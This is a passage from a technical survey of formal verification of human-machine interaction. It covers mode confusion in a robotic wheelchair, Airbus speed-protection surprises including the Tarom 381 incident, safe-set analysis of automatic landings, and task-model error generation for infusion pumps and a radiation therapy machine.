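A user compares his expectations with what he perceives, and he may not perceive everything that happens. In one case, Buth had manually removed an event that the pilot could not notice. Bredereke and Lankenau build this limit on perception into the definition with a function, SENSE, that translates events in the world into events in the user's mind. It can delay an event, lose it, or turn two different events into the same one.

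The 2004 version adds a second function for what the user believes about his own senses. The user is safe from surprise if

SENSE(machine) refines SENSEᴹ(user model),

where SENSEᴹ is the user's idea of what he can perceive. Someone who knows that he cannot see behind him is not surprised when something appears from there. Bredereke and Lankenau define an automation surprise as any failure of this refinement. They define a mode confusion as a failure that remains after both descriptions have lost every detail that is irrelevant to safety.

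Each part of the definition can go wrong, and this gives them four causes of mode confusion:

- *Incorrect knowledge.* The user model is wrong about the machine. The pilot in Rushby's model believed that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude.
- *Incorrect abstraction.* The user knows the relevant fact but leaves it out when he simplifies. A pilot might know about ALT CAP and disregard it as a detail of how the autopilot levels off.
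- *Incorrect observation.* The user cannot perceive an event, or perceives it without taking it in.
- *Incorrect processing.* The user's knowledge is right but he makes a mistake in applying it. Degani forgot that his cruise control was on.

This classification is more useful for choosing a remedy than Leveson's list of error-prone features, because each cause needs a different remedy. A better manual helps with incorrect knowledge but does little for an event nobody can see. The classification also shows how much the other methods leave out. The algorithms that generate user models assume the operator's abstraction, observation and processing are perfect, so they address only the first cause.

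### A wheelchair that steers around obstacles

Bredereke and Lankenau tested their definition on Rolland, a motorised wheelchair with distance sensors and a computer. The user steers with a joystick. If an obstacle is in the way, the computer steers around it and then returns to the original direction. The user does not command this change of mode.

The user model came from Lankenau, who had driven the wheelchair a great deal. He described its behaviour as four processes: halting, driving under the user's control, avoiding an obstacle and steering back. The machine model came from the source code. Both models had to be simplified for the search. For example, speeds from −42 to 84 centimetres per second became three values: standstill, slow and fast. The simplified models took about 720 lines of CSP in total, and a single check covered roughly 100,000 states.

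They found three problems:

- In a curve, the back of the wheelchair swings outwards and can approach an obstacle that the user cannot see. The computer intervenes, and the user sees no reason for it. Bredereke and Lankenau noticed this while writing down the SENSE function, before they ran any search.
- The user feels the joystick at once but takes longer to feel the wheelchair accelerate. He can give a second command before he notices the effect of the first.
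- Lankenau believed that the wheels always straightened when the wheelchair stopped. In fact the user can turn them at a standstill, which he may need to do to get round a nearby obstacle.

The last of these is the most persuasive, because the search found an expert's false belief about his own machine, even though he had seen the source code. It also shows why the choice of user matters, since a beginner might never have formed that belief and would probably have had others.

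Bredereke and Lankenau dealt with the three problems without changing the wheelchair's control software. They gave the user model accurate knowledge of the user's field of vision, assumed that his senses were fast enough, and corrected Lankenau's belief about the wheels. When they ran the search again, they found no more problems. The final proof therefore applies to a well-informed driver with quick senses, and only for as long as he remembers what he has learnt. They had suggested a light to show when the computer was avoiding an obstacle, which would have helped other users too.

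### Does a smaller user model mean an easier machine?

Combéfis and colleagues regard a system as well designed if a fairly simple user model allows full control of it. This suggests using the size of the smallest user model as a measure of difficulty. Such a measure would be attractive, because a program can compute it without anyone having to guess what operators believe. Their own results show the trouble with it:

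| Machine | States | Transitions | States in user model | Transitions in user model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioner | 154 | 885 | 27 | 150 |
| Part of the autopilot | 7,680 | 66,242 | 25 | 180 |

Judged by the number of states, the air conditioner is slightly harder to operate than this part of a Boeing 777 autopilot.

Much of the air conditioner's score comes from how Combéfis and Pecheur modelled it. They gave it five temperature settings and assumed that the "up" button is unavailable at the highest. They point out that if the button is instead modelled as doing nothing there, the operator no longer needs to know the temperature and the user model shrinks, even though the appliance is the same. People also learn one rule, that the buttons change the temperature until it reaches a limit, rather than learning each setting as a separate state. That rule would be no harder to learn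 with fifty settings than with five.

The number of states also depends on the display. If the transmission had a dial showing the level and the gear, the driver would not have to keep track of either. A user model with a single state would be enough, but the driver would still have to learn rules such as "when the dial shows the third gear of LOW, pushing the lever up leads to HIGH". The number of states roughly measures how much an operator has to keep track of, and the number of transitions roughly measures how much he has to know, so a single number cannot represent both.

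Full control also requires the operator to be able to use every function of the machine. Combéfis and Pecheur acknowledge that someone who only cools a room can manage with much less. Heymann and Degani's procedure handles this better because its result depends on the task. Neither approach considers how often a state occurs or how serious a mistake in it would be. Neither group reports an experiment that compares the size of a user model with how quickly people learn a machine or how often they misuse it.

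The measure is more informative when used to compare two versions of the same machine, modelled in the same way. If pushing the lever up from any LOW gear always led to MEDIUM, the driver could ignore the gears and the smallest user model would have three states instead of five. That one irregularity adds two states, and a designer can ask whether it is worth keeping.

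## Airbus speed protection and the problem of continuous flight

Degani and Heymann left open how to analyse hybrid systems, which combine discrete modes with continuously changing quantities. On older Airbus aircraft, the autopilot changed mode by itself when the aircraft flew too fast, so whether this surprised the crew depended on speed, altitude and timing.

### A descent that turned into a climb

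Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, describe how this speed protection worked on the A320. In V/S FPA mode, the autopilot holds a vertical speed or flight path angle that the pilot has selected, while the automatic throttle tries to hold a selected airspeed. The vertical target takes priority, so in a steep descent the aircraft can gain speed even with its engines at idle. If it reached the maximum speed for its flap setting, the autopilot switched to a mode that puts airspeed first. The choice of mode depended on the altitude selected on the control panel:

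- If that altitude was below the aircraft, the autopilot engaged OP DES (open descent).
- If it was above the aircraft, the autopilot engaged OP CLB (open climb), which climbs at maximum thrust.

In a descent, the selected altitude is normally below the aircraft, but on an approach crews select the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. Suppose air traffic control has kept an aircraft too high, and the crew use V/S FPA to descend steeply to the normal path, as Airbus recommended. The aircraft is already below the selected altitude. If a pilot extends the flaps too early, the maximum speed drops below the current speed, the autopilot engages OP CLB, and the aircraft starts to climb.

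The A310 had a similar system. On 24 September 1994 it activated on Tarom Flight 381, which was approaching Paris Orly from Bucharest. *Incident to the Airbus A310 registered YR-LCA operated by Tarom*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes a sudden steep climb and a stall, after which the crew recovered and came round to land. Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Airbus A310-325 YR-LCA* lists 186 people aboard and no deaths.

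The mode change was only one cause of the stall. According to *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems* (Bass, Feigh and colleagues, 2011), the pilots disconnected the autopilot but left the automatic throttle on, which kept commanding high thrust. They then trimmed the aircraft fully nose-up, apparently by accident, and held the nose down with the elevator. When they relaxed the elevator, the aircraft pitched up violently. The investigators' list of causes, which the Aviation Safety Network quotes, includes selecting the go-around altitude too early, extending the slats and flaps hastily, and having difficulty understanding why the throttle was adding thrust.

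After several such incidents Airbus changed the design. The new version stays in V/S FPA and adjusts the descent to keep the speed below the maximum. (Crow and colleagues write that the A330 and A340 had the new version by default, but Bass and colleagues write that they had the old one.)

### An analysis with no aircraft in it

Crow and colleagues first analysed the old design with Murphi, the model checker Rushby had used on the MD-88. Their model had six variables and about ten rules, and it recorded only whether the aircraft was above or below its speed limit, not its actual speed. They used Murphi to check that a descending aircraft never switches to OP CLB, and it found the sequence that had surprised crews. When they modelled Airbus's new design, Murphi reported no problems. This is weak support for the new design, because that design removes the mode change that the property forbids.

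They also compared the old design with a user model that left out the change from V/S FPA to OP CLB, and Murphi found the surprise again. They based the omission on Javaux's theory that pilots learn detailed rules in training and then forget the ones they rarely use. Speed protection may never activate in a pilot's career.

Specialists can overlook this case too. For a separate study, Javaux asked seven Airbus instructors and test pilots how dangerous it would be for a pilot not to know each condition behind 268 possible mode transitions on the A340. To answer, they tried to recall incidents and difficult situations. Crow and colleagues report that this approach did not reveal the OP CLB surprise, and they argue that this supports exhaustive search.

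Bass and colleagues, including Rushby, later objected that in these discrete models "no aircraft is present!" The models compare the pilot's expectation with the state of the automation, which the pilot often cannot see, but the aircraft's movement is what surprises the pilot. A model that contains only modes cannot distinguish a mode change that has almost no effect from one that causes a climb of several hundred feet. It also cannot show whether the sequence of speeds in a counterexample is possible in flight.

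Adding the aircraft to the model is difficult because accurate models of its flight use differential equations, with a different set for each flap setting. A simulator can solve them for one flight at a time, but an exhaustive search has to cover every possible flight. According to Bass and colleagues, formal methods for hybrid systems could seldom handle more than five continuous variables in 2011.

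### Rules in place of equations

Bass and colleagues replaced the equations with rough rules that relate the aircraft's present state to its later ones. For example, if the nose points up and nothing else changes, the altitude will be higher later. They argue that these rules are accurate enough for studying automation surprises, because pilots can only roughly simulate an aircraft in their heads.

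Such rules over-approximate the aircraft's motion by allowing everything a real aircraft can do and much that it cannot. As with Rushby's loose rules for the MD-88, the extra behaviour can cause false alarms but cannot hide a real fault, provided the rules are true. Bass and colleagues acknowledge that an aircraft in a downdraft can lose altitude with its nose up, and so can an aircraft in a stall.

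The model has three main parts:

- The *pilots* expect to climb, descend or fly level. They can select an altitude, start a climb or descent, move the flaps or do nothing.
- The *automation* selects the mode, thrust and pitch.
- The *airplane* takes on any new speed and altitude at each step.

Two further parts monitor the others. One marks a run as invalid when a step breaks a rule of motion. The other raises an alarm if the aircraft rises by more than 90 in one step while the pilots expect to descend. (The model gives no units, but the numbers appear to be in feet and knots.) The property to check is that no valid run raises the alarm.

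Murphi lists states one by one, which is impossible when altitude can be any real number. Bass and colleagues instead used a technique called infinite bounded model checking. Rushby (2016), in the lecture *Formal Models for Human-Machine Interactions*, gives the formula behind it:

*I*(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ ¬(*P*(*s*₀) ∧ … ∧ *P*(*s*ₖ)).

Here *s*₀ to *s*ₖ are successive states, *I* describes the allowed starting states, *T* describes the allowed steps, and *P* is the property. The formula is true when the states form an allowed run of *k* steps that breaks the property somewhere. An SMT solver, a program that handles logic and arithmetic together, looks for numbers that make the formula true, and any it finds are a counterexample. If it finds none, the model checker tries a larger *k*.

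The program found a counterexample in a fraction of a second, but an absurd one. The airspeed jumped from 200 to 401, just over the limit of 400 for an aircraft with its flaps in, and later fell to zero while the aircraft climbed. No rule had said that speed must change gradually. Bass and colleagues therefore limited changes in airspeed to 10 per step and tied altitude more closely to pitch. The next counterexample was the known surprise, with a selected altitude of 3,291:

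| Event | Mode | Airspeed | Speed limit | Altitude | Pilots expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | other | 200 | 400 | 3,000 | level flight |
| Pilots select a descent | V/S FPA | 201 | 400 | 2,989 | descent |
| Pilots extend the flaps | V/S FPA | 200 | 180 | 2,988 | descent |
| Autopilot changes mode | OP CLB | 201 | 180 | 2,989 | descent |
| Autopilot starts to climb | OP CLB | 200 | 180 | 2,990 | descent |
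| Climb continues | OP CLB | 190 | 180 | 3,291 | descent |

Bass and colleagues call this scenario plausible but concede that its pitch angles are not. The last step is also odd, because the aircraft gains 301 feet at a pitch of one fiftieth of a degree. If it climbed at that angle, an aircraft flying at 200 knots would take about forty minutes to gain that height, yet the airspeed rule assumes that a step is short. The solver could produce this step because the new rules set a minimum climb for each pitch angle but no maximum.

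The gap probably does not affect the main finding. In OP CLB the model allows any pitch up to 30 degrees, so the solver could have satisfied a tighter rule with a steeper climb. But the new rules make it harder to use the model as proof. The original rule about pitch and altitude holds over any length of time. Whether a limit of 10 per step holds depends on how long a step lasts, which the model does not specify. If the limit rules out flights that could really happen, the analysis could miss a fault that occurs in them.

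A search to depth *k* also covers only runs of up to *k* steps. A related technique, *k*-induction, can sometimes extend the result to runs of any length. Bass and colleagues looked only for counterexamples and did not apply the model to Airbus's new design.

### Flying the counterexample in a simulation

The rules of motion were crude, so the next step was to try the scenario with realistic ones. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) did this for the Tarom case in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*. In an agent-based simulation, separate programs represent the pilots and the automation, and each acts at its own pace while the aircraft moves continuously. According to Rushby's lecture, they used a simulator called Work Models that Compute. In an example from Amy Pritchett, who has worked on these models, the automation adjusts the airspeed every 0.02 seconds,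 while the pilot may not update the target speed for another 60 seconds.

The simulation supplies the timing that the solver's model lacked. The simulated aircraft still climbed when the speed, flaps and altitude changed at realistic rates, so the scenario is not a product of the model's loose rules. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2014), a longer account, reports that both methods found the Tarom surprise and that the simulation found others associated with the same flight logic.

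As with the MD-88, the researchers knew about the surprise before they began, so finding it again shows that the two methods can work together, but not that they would have predicted it. The additional surprises suggest that an exhaustive search can still miss problems, because it finds only violations of the property it has been given. For example, the alarm in the 2011 model could not detect an aircraft that descended while its pilots expected to climb.

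Even so, a simulation cannot replace the search, because it covers only the flights that someone chooses to run.

### The states from which safety can be kept

Meeko Oishi, Claire Tomlin and their colleagues analysed hybrid systems by first calculating the states from which an aircraft can still stay safe, rather than starting with what a pilot expects. They then checked whether the display gives the pilot enough information to keep the aircraft within those states.

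Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues (2008), in *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems*, introduce the method with a driver approaching a traffic light that turns yellow. The light stays yellow for 4 seconds, the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the intersection is 10 metres long. The car can brake at 4 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², up to a speed limit of 24 m/s. At speed *v*, stopping takes 1.5*v* + *v*²/8 metres. A similar calculation gives the greatest distance from which the car can clear the intersection before the light turns red:

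| Speed when the light turns yellow | Can stop from | Can get through from |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 51 m or more | 56 m or less |
| 20 m/s | 80 m or more | 76 m or less |
| 24 m/s | 108 m or more | 86 m or less |

At 15 m/s and 53 metres, the driver can do either, but at 20 m/s and 78 metres he can do neither, and no display can help him. Elsewhere, only one choice works, and he needs to know which. Oishi and colleagues reduce this to five messages on a dashboard device, such as "Slow to Stop" and "Accelerate or Brake".

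For an aircraft, the calculation starts from the flight envelope *W*₀, the range of speeds, flight path angles and other quantities within which it can fly safely. Being inside the envelope is not enough, because an aircraft near the edge may be about to leave it with no way to stop. The safe set is

*W* = {*x* in *W*₀ : some use of the controls keeps the aircraft in *W*₀ for the next *t* seconds}.

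A program works backwards from the edge of the envelope and removes every state from which the aircraft would leave it whatever the autopilot did. It also computes how the autopilot must act at the boundary of *W* to keep the aircraft inside.

The main example is an automatic landing that the pilot may have to abandon. Just before touchdown, the flaps are at Flaps-30 and the engines are at idle. To go around, the pilot pushes a lever and changes the flaps to Flaps-20, and the automatic throttle applies full thrust. In *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing* (2002), Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues give a minimum speed of 55.57 m/s for landing with Flaps-30 and 63.79 m/s for a go-around with Flaps-20. An aircraft at 60 m/s can therefore land safely, but if the pilot starts a go-around and changes the flaps at once, it is immediately too slow.

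The autopilot cannot avoid such states, because an aircraft has to pass through them to land. The pilot therefore needs to know when the aircraft is in one. A display that shows only the landing mode looks the same whether or not a go-around is safe, so it would fail the test that Degani and Heymann applied to the unpredictable autopilot.

To apply that test by computer, Oishi and colleagues turn the continuous model back into a state machine. They divide each mode into regions according to which safe sets overlap there, and make each region a state. The analyst can then compare the state machine with an existing display, or use a procedure like Heymann and Degani's to design a smaller display. Besides error states and blocking states, the 2002 comparison covers changes that the display indicates but the aircraft cannot make.

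In the 2002 model, the pilot changed the flaps at the moment he started the go-around. In the 2008 model, he could change the flaps and raise the landing gear in any order, before or after the aircraft began to climb. This considerably enlarged the region from which a go-around is safe, because the aircraft could gain speed before the flaps moved. It also raised the number of states in the machine to 111. The proposed display shows the recommended actions in each state and crosses out actions that would make the aircraft unsafe.

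Oishi and colleagues say that tests in a commercial flight simulator confirmed problems their method had predicted. They devote only two sentences to these tests and do not say what the problems were or how many pilots took part.

### What each route guarantees, and at what cost

Oishi and colleagues' result is closer to a proof of safety. Within the limits of the model and the time horizon *t*, if an aircraft starts in the safe set and its autopilot follows the computed control law, only the pilot's actions can take it out of that set. The analysis assumes that the pilot takes in everything on the display, but it does not guarantee that the pilot will act on it.

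This takes far more computation than Bass and colleagues' search. The landing model has only three continuous variables (speed, flight path angle and altitude), yet calculating the safe sets took up to an hour on a coarse grid and up to a day on a fine one. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables require a million points and six require a trillion, so the method faces a continuous form of state explosion.

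The methods also check for different faults. The Airbus speed protection put the aircraft into a climb to keep its speed within limits. The mode change that surprised the Tarom crew could therefore count as safe in an analysis that defines safety as staying inside the flight envelope. Bass and colleagues' model would detect the surprise, because its alarm compares the aircraft's direction with the pilots' expectation. But the model has no minimum flying speed, so it could not reveal that an aircraft was too slow to go around.

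Later tools have made the solver-based approach more powerful. By 2016 Rushby considered the model checker he had used on the Airbus "rather old" and listed newer ones, such as nuXmv and Spacer, that can prove a property for runs of any length as well as find counterexamples. Ashish Tiwari and Sriram Sankaranarayanan had also shown how to derive rules of motion from an aircraft's equations instead of relying on an analyst's intuition, although the derivation takes a lot of computation.

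Other researchers have used safe sets to control the aircraft as well as to design displays. Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, update the safe envelope to account for failures and configuration changes, and the flight controls keep the aircraft inside it. This could prevent a loss of control that a display would only warn about. However, the limits at which the automation intervenes can then change during a flight, so a pilot who has learnt them from a manual may no longer know where they are.

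## Medical pumps and a radiation machine: modelling what the operator does

Rushby's model of the MD-88 allowed the pilot to use any control at any moment. This is a good way to look for surprises, but it does not represent the procedure an operator follows to do a job. A nurse setting up a pain-relief pump, for example, enters the dose, enters the delay between doses and starts the treatment. A hospital may want to know whether this procedure is safe when she follows it, and what happens when she gets one step wrong.

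A task model is a formal description of the steps an operator takes to reach a goal. Human-factors engineers already describe tasks when they design displays, procedures and training, so an analyst can usually build on existing descriptions. Matthew Bolton and Ellen Bass of the University of Virginia developed a language for task models called the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM). A program can translate models written in EOFM into input for a model checker. *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) defines the language in full.

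### Activities, conditions and order

An EOFM has the shape of a tree. At the top is an activity with a goal, such as setting the delay. It divides into smaller activities, which eventually divide into actions, such as pressing a key. The analyst can give each activity up to three conditions:

- The *precondition* must be true before the activity starts.
- The *repeat condition* must be true for the operator to do the activity again.
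- The *completion condition* is true once the activity has achieved its purpose.

An ordering operator determines how the parts of an activity fit together:

| Operator | What the person does |
|---|---|
| ord | all the parts, in the order listed |
| and | all the parts, in any order |
| or | one or more of the parts |
| optor | any number of the parts, or none |
| xor | exactly one of the parts |
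| sync | all the parts at the same time |

"And", "or" and "optor" each have two versions, depending on whether the parts can overlap in time.

While the model runs, every activity and action is *ready*, *executing* or *done*. An activity starts executing when the activity above it is executing, the ordering operator allows it, its precondition is true and its completion condition is false. If the completion condition is already true, the activity goes straight to *done*, because the operator has nothing left to do. Once the parts of an executing activity have finished, the activity is done if its completion condition is true. If that condition is false and the repeat condition is true, the operator repeats the activity.

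### Setting a delay of 20 minutes

Bolton (2010), in *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods*, applies the language to the Baxter Ipump. This hospital pump lets patients give themselves doses of pain medication, with a minimum delay between doses. To enter a number, a nurse moves a cursor between the digits with the left and right keys and changes a digit with the up key. The clear key sets the number to zero, and the enter key accepts the number.

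The part of the task model for entering the delay has three activities:

- *Set delay* starts when the pump shows the delay screen and is complete when the screen changes. It consists of *change value* and *accept value*, in that order.
- *Change value* starts, and repeats, while the displayed number differs from the prescribed one. It is complete when the two match. Each time round, the nurse changes a digit, moves the cursor or clears the number, or does more than one of these.
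- *Accept value* consists of pressing enter.

Suppose the prescribed delay is 20 minutes and the display starts at 00, with the cursor under the first digit. The shortest run is:

| Event | Display | Set delay | Change value | Accept value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay screen appears | 00 | ready | ready | ready |
| Nurse begins the task | 00 | executing | executing | ready |
| Nurse presses up | 10 | executing | executing | ready |
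| Nurse presses up | 20 | executing | done | ready |
| Nurse presses enter | next screen | done | done | done |

After the first press the display shows 10, so *change value* repeats. The model also allows longer runs, in which the nurse clears the number and starts again or moves the cursor back and forth, and a search covers them all.

The translation program gives each activity and action a variable whose value is ready, executing or done, and turns each permitted change into a rule. The output is in the language of SAL, a set of model-checking tools. The analyst writes the rest of the system by hand: the prescription, the display and keys, the pump's internal logic and, where it matters, the environment.

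The person and the machine have to take turns, which requires two extra variables in SAL. One is true when the machine can accept a key press, and the other is true when the person has just made one. Each key press therefore takes four steps: the person acts, the machine responds, the person registers the response, and the machine becomes ready again.

### A pump too large to search

Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, described the first attempt to check the pump, and Bolton's dissertation gives the details. The model came from the user's manual, correspondence with hospital staff and the pump itself. They checked two properties:

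- *No one can ever program the prescribed treatment.* They expected this to be false. The counterexample would show someone programming the pump correctly, which would confirm that the model worked.
- *The pump never delivers patient-controlled doses with no delay between them.* They expected this to be true, and a proof would make SAL cover the whole model and report its size.

SAL spent more than 24 hours converting their first model into its internal form, then ran out of memory. The problem was that a prescription can contain seven numbers, and the model allowed each to go up to 99,999. Even with only whole numbers, two such settings have ten billion combinations. Modellers usually replace a number with a few categories, such as "low" and "high", but this task model needs the digits because a nurse edits the number one digit at a time.

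Bolton and Bass had to remove parts of the pump from the model instead. The second version left out the choice of units, the priming of the tube, the initial dose, the lock and security code, and the alert that sounds when someone leaves the pump half programmed, and it had only four possible prescriptions. The third kept just the dose, the delay, and the keys for switching the pump on and off and starting and stopping treatment, which made it possible to include 495 prescriptions.

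In all three versions the operator could press any key at any time. In the last version, the task model took over.

| Pump model | Operator | Time to find a correct run | Time to prove the delay property | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programming procedure | any key | no result | no result | unknown |
| Reduced, four prescriptions | any key | 5.9 hours | out of memory | unknown |
| Dose and delay only | any key | 6 seconds | 129 seconds | 78,768,682,750 |
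| Dose and delay only | task model | 57 seconds | 10.6 hours | 1,534,862,538 |

The delay property held in both of the smaller models, and the study found no problem with the way people would use the pump. An earlier paper, *Formal Modeling of Erroneous Human Behavior and its Implications for Model Checking*, had suggested that modelling the operator might ease state explosion, since someone who follows a procedure takes the machine into fewer states than someone who presses keys at random. The study's main result was that the task model did remove 98 per cent of the states, but the search took almost 300 times as long.

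This is possible because SAL's symbolic model checker, unlike Murphi, represents large sets of states with a compact diagram, which let it cover 79 billion states in about two minutes. The running time depends on how complicated the diagram becomes and how many steps the search takes. The task model added 48 variables and raised the number of steps from 259 to 437, which probably accounts for most of the delay. Bolton does not settle what determines the balance in other systems.

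### Adding errors to a correct procedure

A task model that contains only correct behaviour can show that a machine is safe if everyone follows the procedure. Researchers had added mistakes to such models by hand, but this covers only the mistakes an analyst thinks of. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) produces them automatically, using the psychologist Erik Hollnagel's classification of errors by outward form rather than cause.

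The program replaces every action in the task model with a choice. The operator can perform the correct action, skip it, or perform any action the machine offers, whether before, after or instead of the correct one. Each error adds one to a counter. When the counter reaches a maximum set by the analyst, the operator makes no more errors.

With one error allowed, the search covers every omission, repetition and intruding action at every point in the task. More complicated errors count as more than one. Reversing two steps, for example, counts as two errors, because the operator performs the later step too soon and then omits it when its turn comes. The program does not generate timing errors, such as acting too late.

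### An x-ray beam without its spreader

Bolton tried the generator on a model of a radiation therapy machine that treats shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with x-rays. X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current, so the machine moves a spreader into place to widen and weaken the beam. Without the spreader, the beam can deliver a lethal dose at x-ray power.

The operator presses X or E to choose the treatment, enter to confirm the data on the screen, and B to fire once the screen shows that the beam is ready. The up key goes back one screen. The property to check was:

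never (the beam fires, and its power is set for x-rays, and the spreader is out of place).

When the operator made no errors, the property held. SAL covered 1,648 states in less than a second. With one error allowed, it found a counterexample after 38 seconds. The prescription in this run is for the electron beam:

| Event | Screen | Beam power | Spreader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | choose treatment | not set | out |
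| Operator presses X by mistake | confirm x-rays | x-ray | in |
| Operator presses up | choose treatment | x-ray | in |
| Operator presses E | confirm electron beam | x-ray, about to change | out |
| Operator presses enter | prepare electron beam | x-ray, about to change | out |
| Beam becomes ready and operator presses B | treatment given | x-ray | out |

The operator spots her mistake at once, corrects it and makes no further errors. But the machine withdraws the spreader immediately and takes longer to reduce the power, so for a short time the screen shows the electron beam while the power is still set for x-rays.

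Bolton changed the design so that the beam could not become ready until its power matched the chosen treatment. After this change, the property held even with one error allowed, and the search took 42 seconds and covered 45,290 states. He also rechecked the original design in SAL, excluding runs in which the operator pressed X instead of E. The property also held in that check, so no other single error of the kinds generated could cause the overdose.

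The fault closely resembles one in the Therac-25, a real machine whose overdoses killed several people. Bolton built the slow change of power into the model, so the search rediscovered a known problem, as with the MD-88 and the Tarom flight, although nobody had to specify which error to try.

A simpler search would probably have found the overdose as well. When Bolton let the operator press any key at any time, the model had 4,400 states, about a tenth as many as the model that allowed one error. The fatal sequence uses only keys that the machine accepts, so it must be among the runs of the smaller model. The larger model shows that a single slip, promptly corrected, is enough to cause the overdose. It can also be used to check whether patients always receive the prescribed type of treatment. The smaller model can't be used for this, because an operator who presses keys at random would violate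 that property on any machine.

### Why each extra error costs so much

Allowing one error made the radiation model 27 times larger. To measure the growth, Bolton used a task with a single action and varied the number of errors allowed and the number of different actions available to the operator:

| Errors allowed | States with one available action | States with four available actions |
|---|---|---|
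| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 96 | 174 |
| 2 | 360 | 1,430 |
| 3 | 1,152 | 10,710 |
| 4 | 3,360 | 74,850 |

With four actions available, each error after the first multiplies the number of states by about seven or eight. This is a small example of state explosion. For each additional error, the program adds another slot for a wrong action to every action in the task, and the values of each slot's variables can combine with those of all the others.

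Much of this growth is unnecessary, because the same wrong key press can happen through different slots, which produces states that differ only in the program's bookkeeping. The model of the random key-presser also suggests this, since it has far fewer states even though that operator can do everything the error-prone one can and more.

### Misjudging when to start and stop

Bolton's other generator avoids the extra slots by leaving the actions unchanged and letting the operator misapply the conditions on an activity. It draws on the psychologist James Reason's account of slips, in which someone who knows the procedure fails to pay attention at the right moment.

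| What happens to the activity | Correct if | Generated slip |
|---|---|---|
| It starts | the precondition is true and the completion condition is false | starting it at the wrong time |
| The operator skips it | the completion condition is true | skipping it when it still needs doing |
| It repeats | the repeat condition is true and the completion condition is false | repeating it unnecessarily |
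| It finishes | the completion condition is true | stopping too soon |

Raising the maximum number of slips only lets the error counter run further, without adding new slots. In a small test, the number of states grew linearly, from 208 with one permitted slip to 778 with four, a rise of a little under 200 for each extra slip.

Bolton used this generator on the pump after reducing the model again, to whole-number doses of up to 10 millilitres, delays of up to 20 minutes and four prescriptions. The property to be checked was that whenever the pump is giving treatment, the dose and delay match the prescription. It held for a nurse who made no slips, in a check that took 9 minutes and covered 4,897,845 states.

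With one slip allowed, SAL found a counterexample in 86 seconds. In it, a nurse who has to enter a delay of 20 minutes presses up only once, which gives 10, then presses enter and starts the treatment. The patient can now take doses twice as often as prescribed.

This result is unsurprising, because the pump cannot check an entry against the doctor's prescription and will accept any permitted number. Bolton then changed the pump so that it would not start until the nurse had gone through the entered values again. With this change, the property held with one slip allowed, in a check that took 51 minutes and covered 210,249,809 states.

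However, a nurse in the model who has used up her one slip while entering the delay cannot make another during the review, so she is certain to notice the wrong number. Real reviews fail when someone tired or interrupted presses enter at every screen. With two slips allowed, the model would presumably let her miss the wrong number during the review too. The proof usefully shows that the review protects against one slip, but this result depends heavily on the maximum number of slips the analyst set.

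### Smaller models and sampled runs

A later version of the EOFM translator reduces this bookkeeping. It keeps variables for actions but computes the state of most activities from the actions below them, which removes many intermediate steps. In tests on existing models, this roughly halved the number of states and the running time, and the pump model shrank by much more. The number of states still grows exponentially as an analyst adds tasks.

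Another possibility is to move the task out of the model and into the property. Bolton (2012), in *Automatic validation and failure diagnosis of human-device interfaces using task analytic models*, does this to find out whether an interface allows people to do their work at all. Take an activity with precondition *x*, completion condition *z* and a part whose condition is *y*. The program generates the claim

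G ¬(*x* ∧ F(*y* ∧ F *z*)),

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". The claim is that *x* never occurs with *y* and then *z* to follow. A counterexample shows a way to do the task, and if there is none, the interface does not support it. To find out why, the analyst empties the task model and restores its conditions one at a time until the counterexample disappears. The search covers only the interface and the machine behind it, but it shows whether a task is possible and not whether errors in it are dangerous.

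The choice of error generator also affects what a search can find. Bolton, Molinaro and Houser (2019), in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior*, report that neither of the earlier generators could reproduce the failure the other had found. This is puzzling for the radiation machine, because in the 2010 model an operator who misapplied the condition for choosing x-rays would also press X. Their new generator classifies errors by where they depart from the task, and they report that it accounts for both failures. They also applied it to the procedure for firing an Apache helicopter's weapons and found previously unknown failures, which is better evidence for the approach than reproducing another known failure.

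All these searches treat a common slip and a very rare one alike. *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios* describes a framework for robots that work with people, with examples from healthcare, in which the designer sets how likely each type of error is. It uses statistical model checking, which estimates the probability of an outcome from a sample of runs. This avoids having to cover every state, but a sample can miss a rare and dangerous run, and someone has to supply realistic error rates.

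### Errors that follow from how people think

Unlike Bolton's generators, which can produce an error without a reason for it, the work of Curzon, Rukšėnas and Blandford starts from the reasons operators make errors. Bolton and colleagues trace this work to models in which an operator has goals, beliefs about the device, information from its display and a set of possible actions. The operator's behaviour, including any errors, follows from these.

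One example is the post-completion error, in which someone achieves the main goal and forgets a remaining step, such as taking the bank card after the cash has come out. A cognitive model can produce this error because the person's goal is already satisfied. Bolton's generators would include the same omission among many others, but would not mark it as more likely than the rest. Curzon and his colleagues also compared novices with experts, whose different knowledge leads them to different errors. Later versions of their model included the effects of mental workload and how noticeable a cue is.

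The cognitive approach is better at explaining why an error happens, which helps a designer choose a remedy. If people leave their cards in a cash machine because they already have their money, the machine should return the card first. But a cognitive model can produce only errors whose causes someone has put into it. Bolton and colleagues add that human-factors engineers use cognitive models less often than task models, so an analyst is less likely to have one already.

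### What a task model misses

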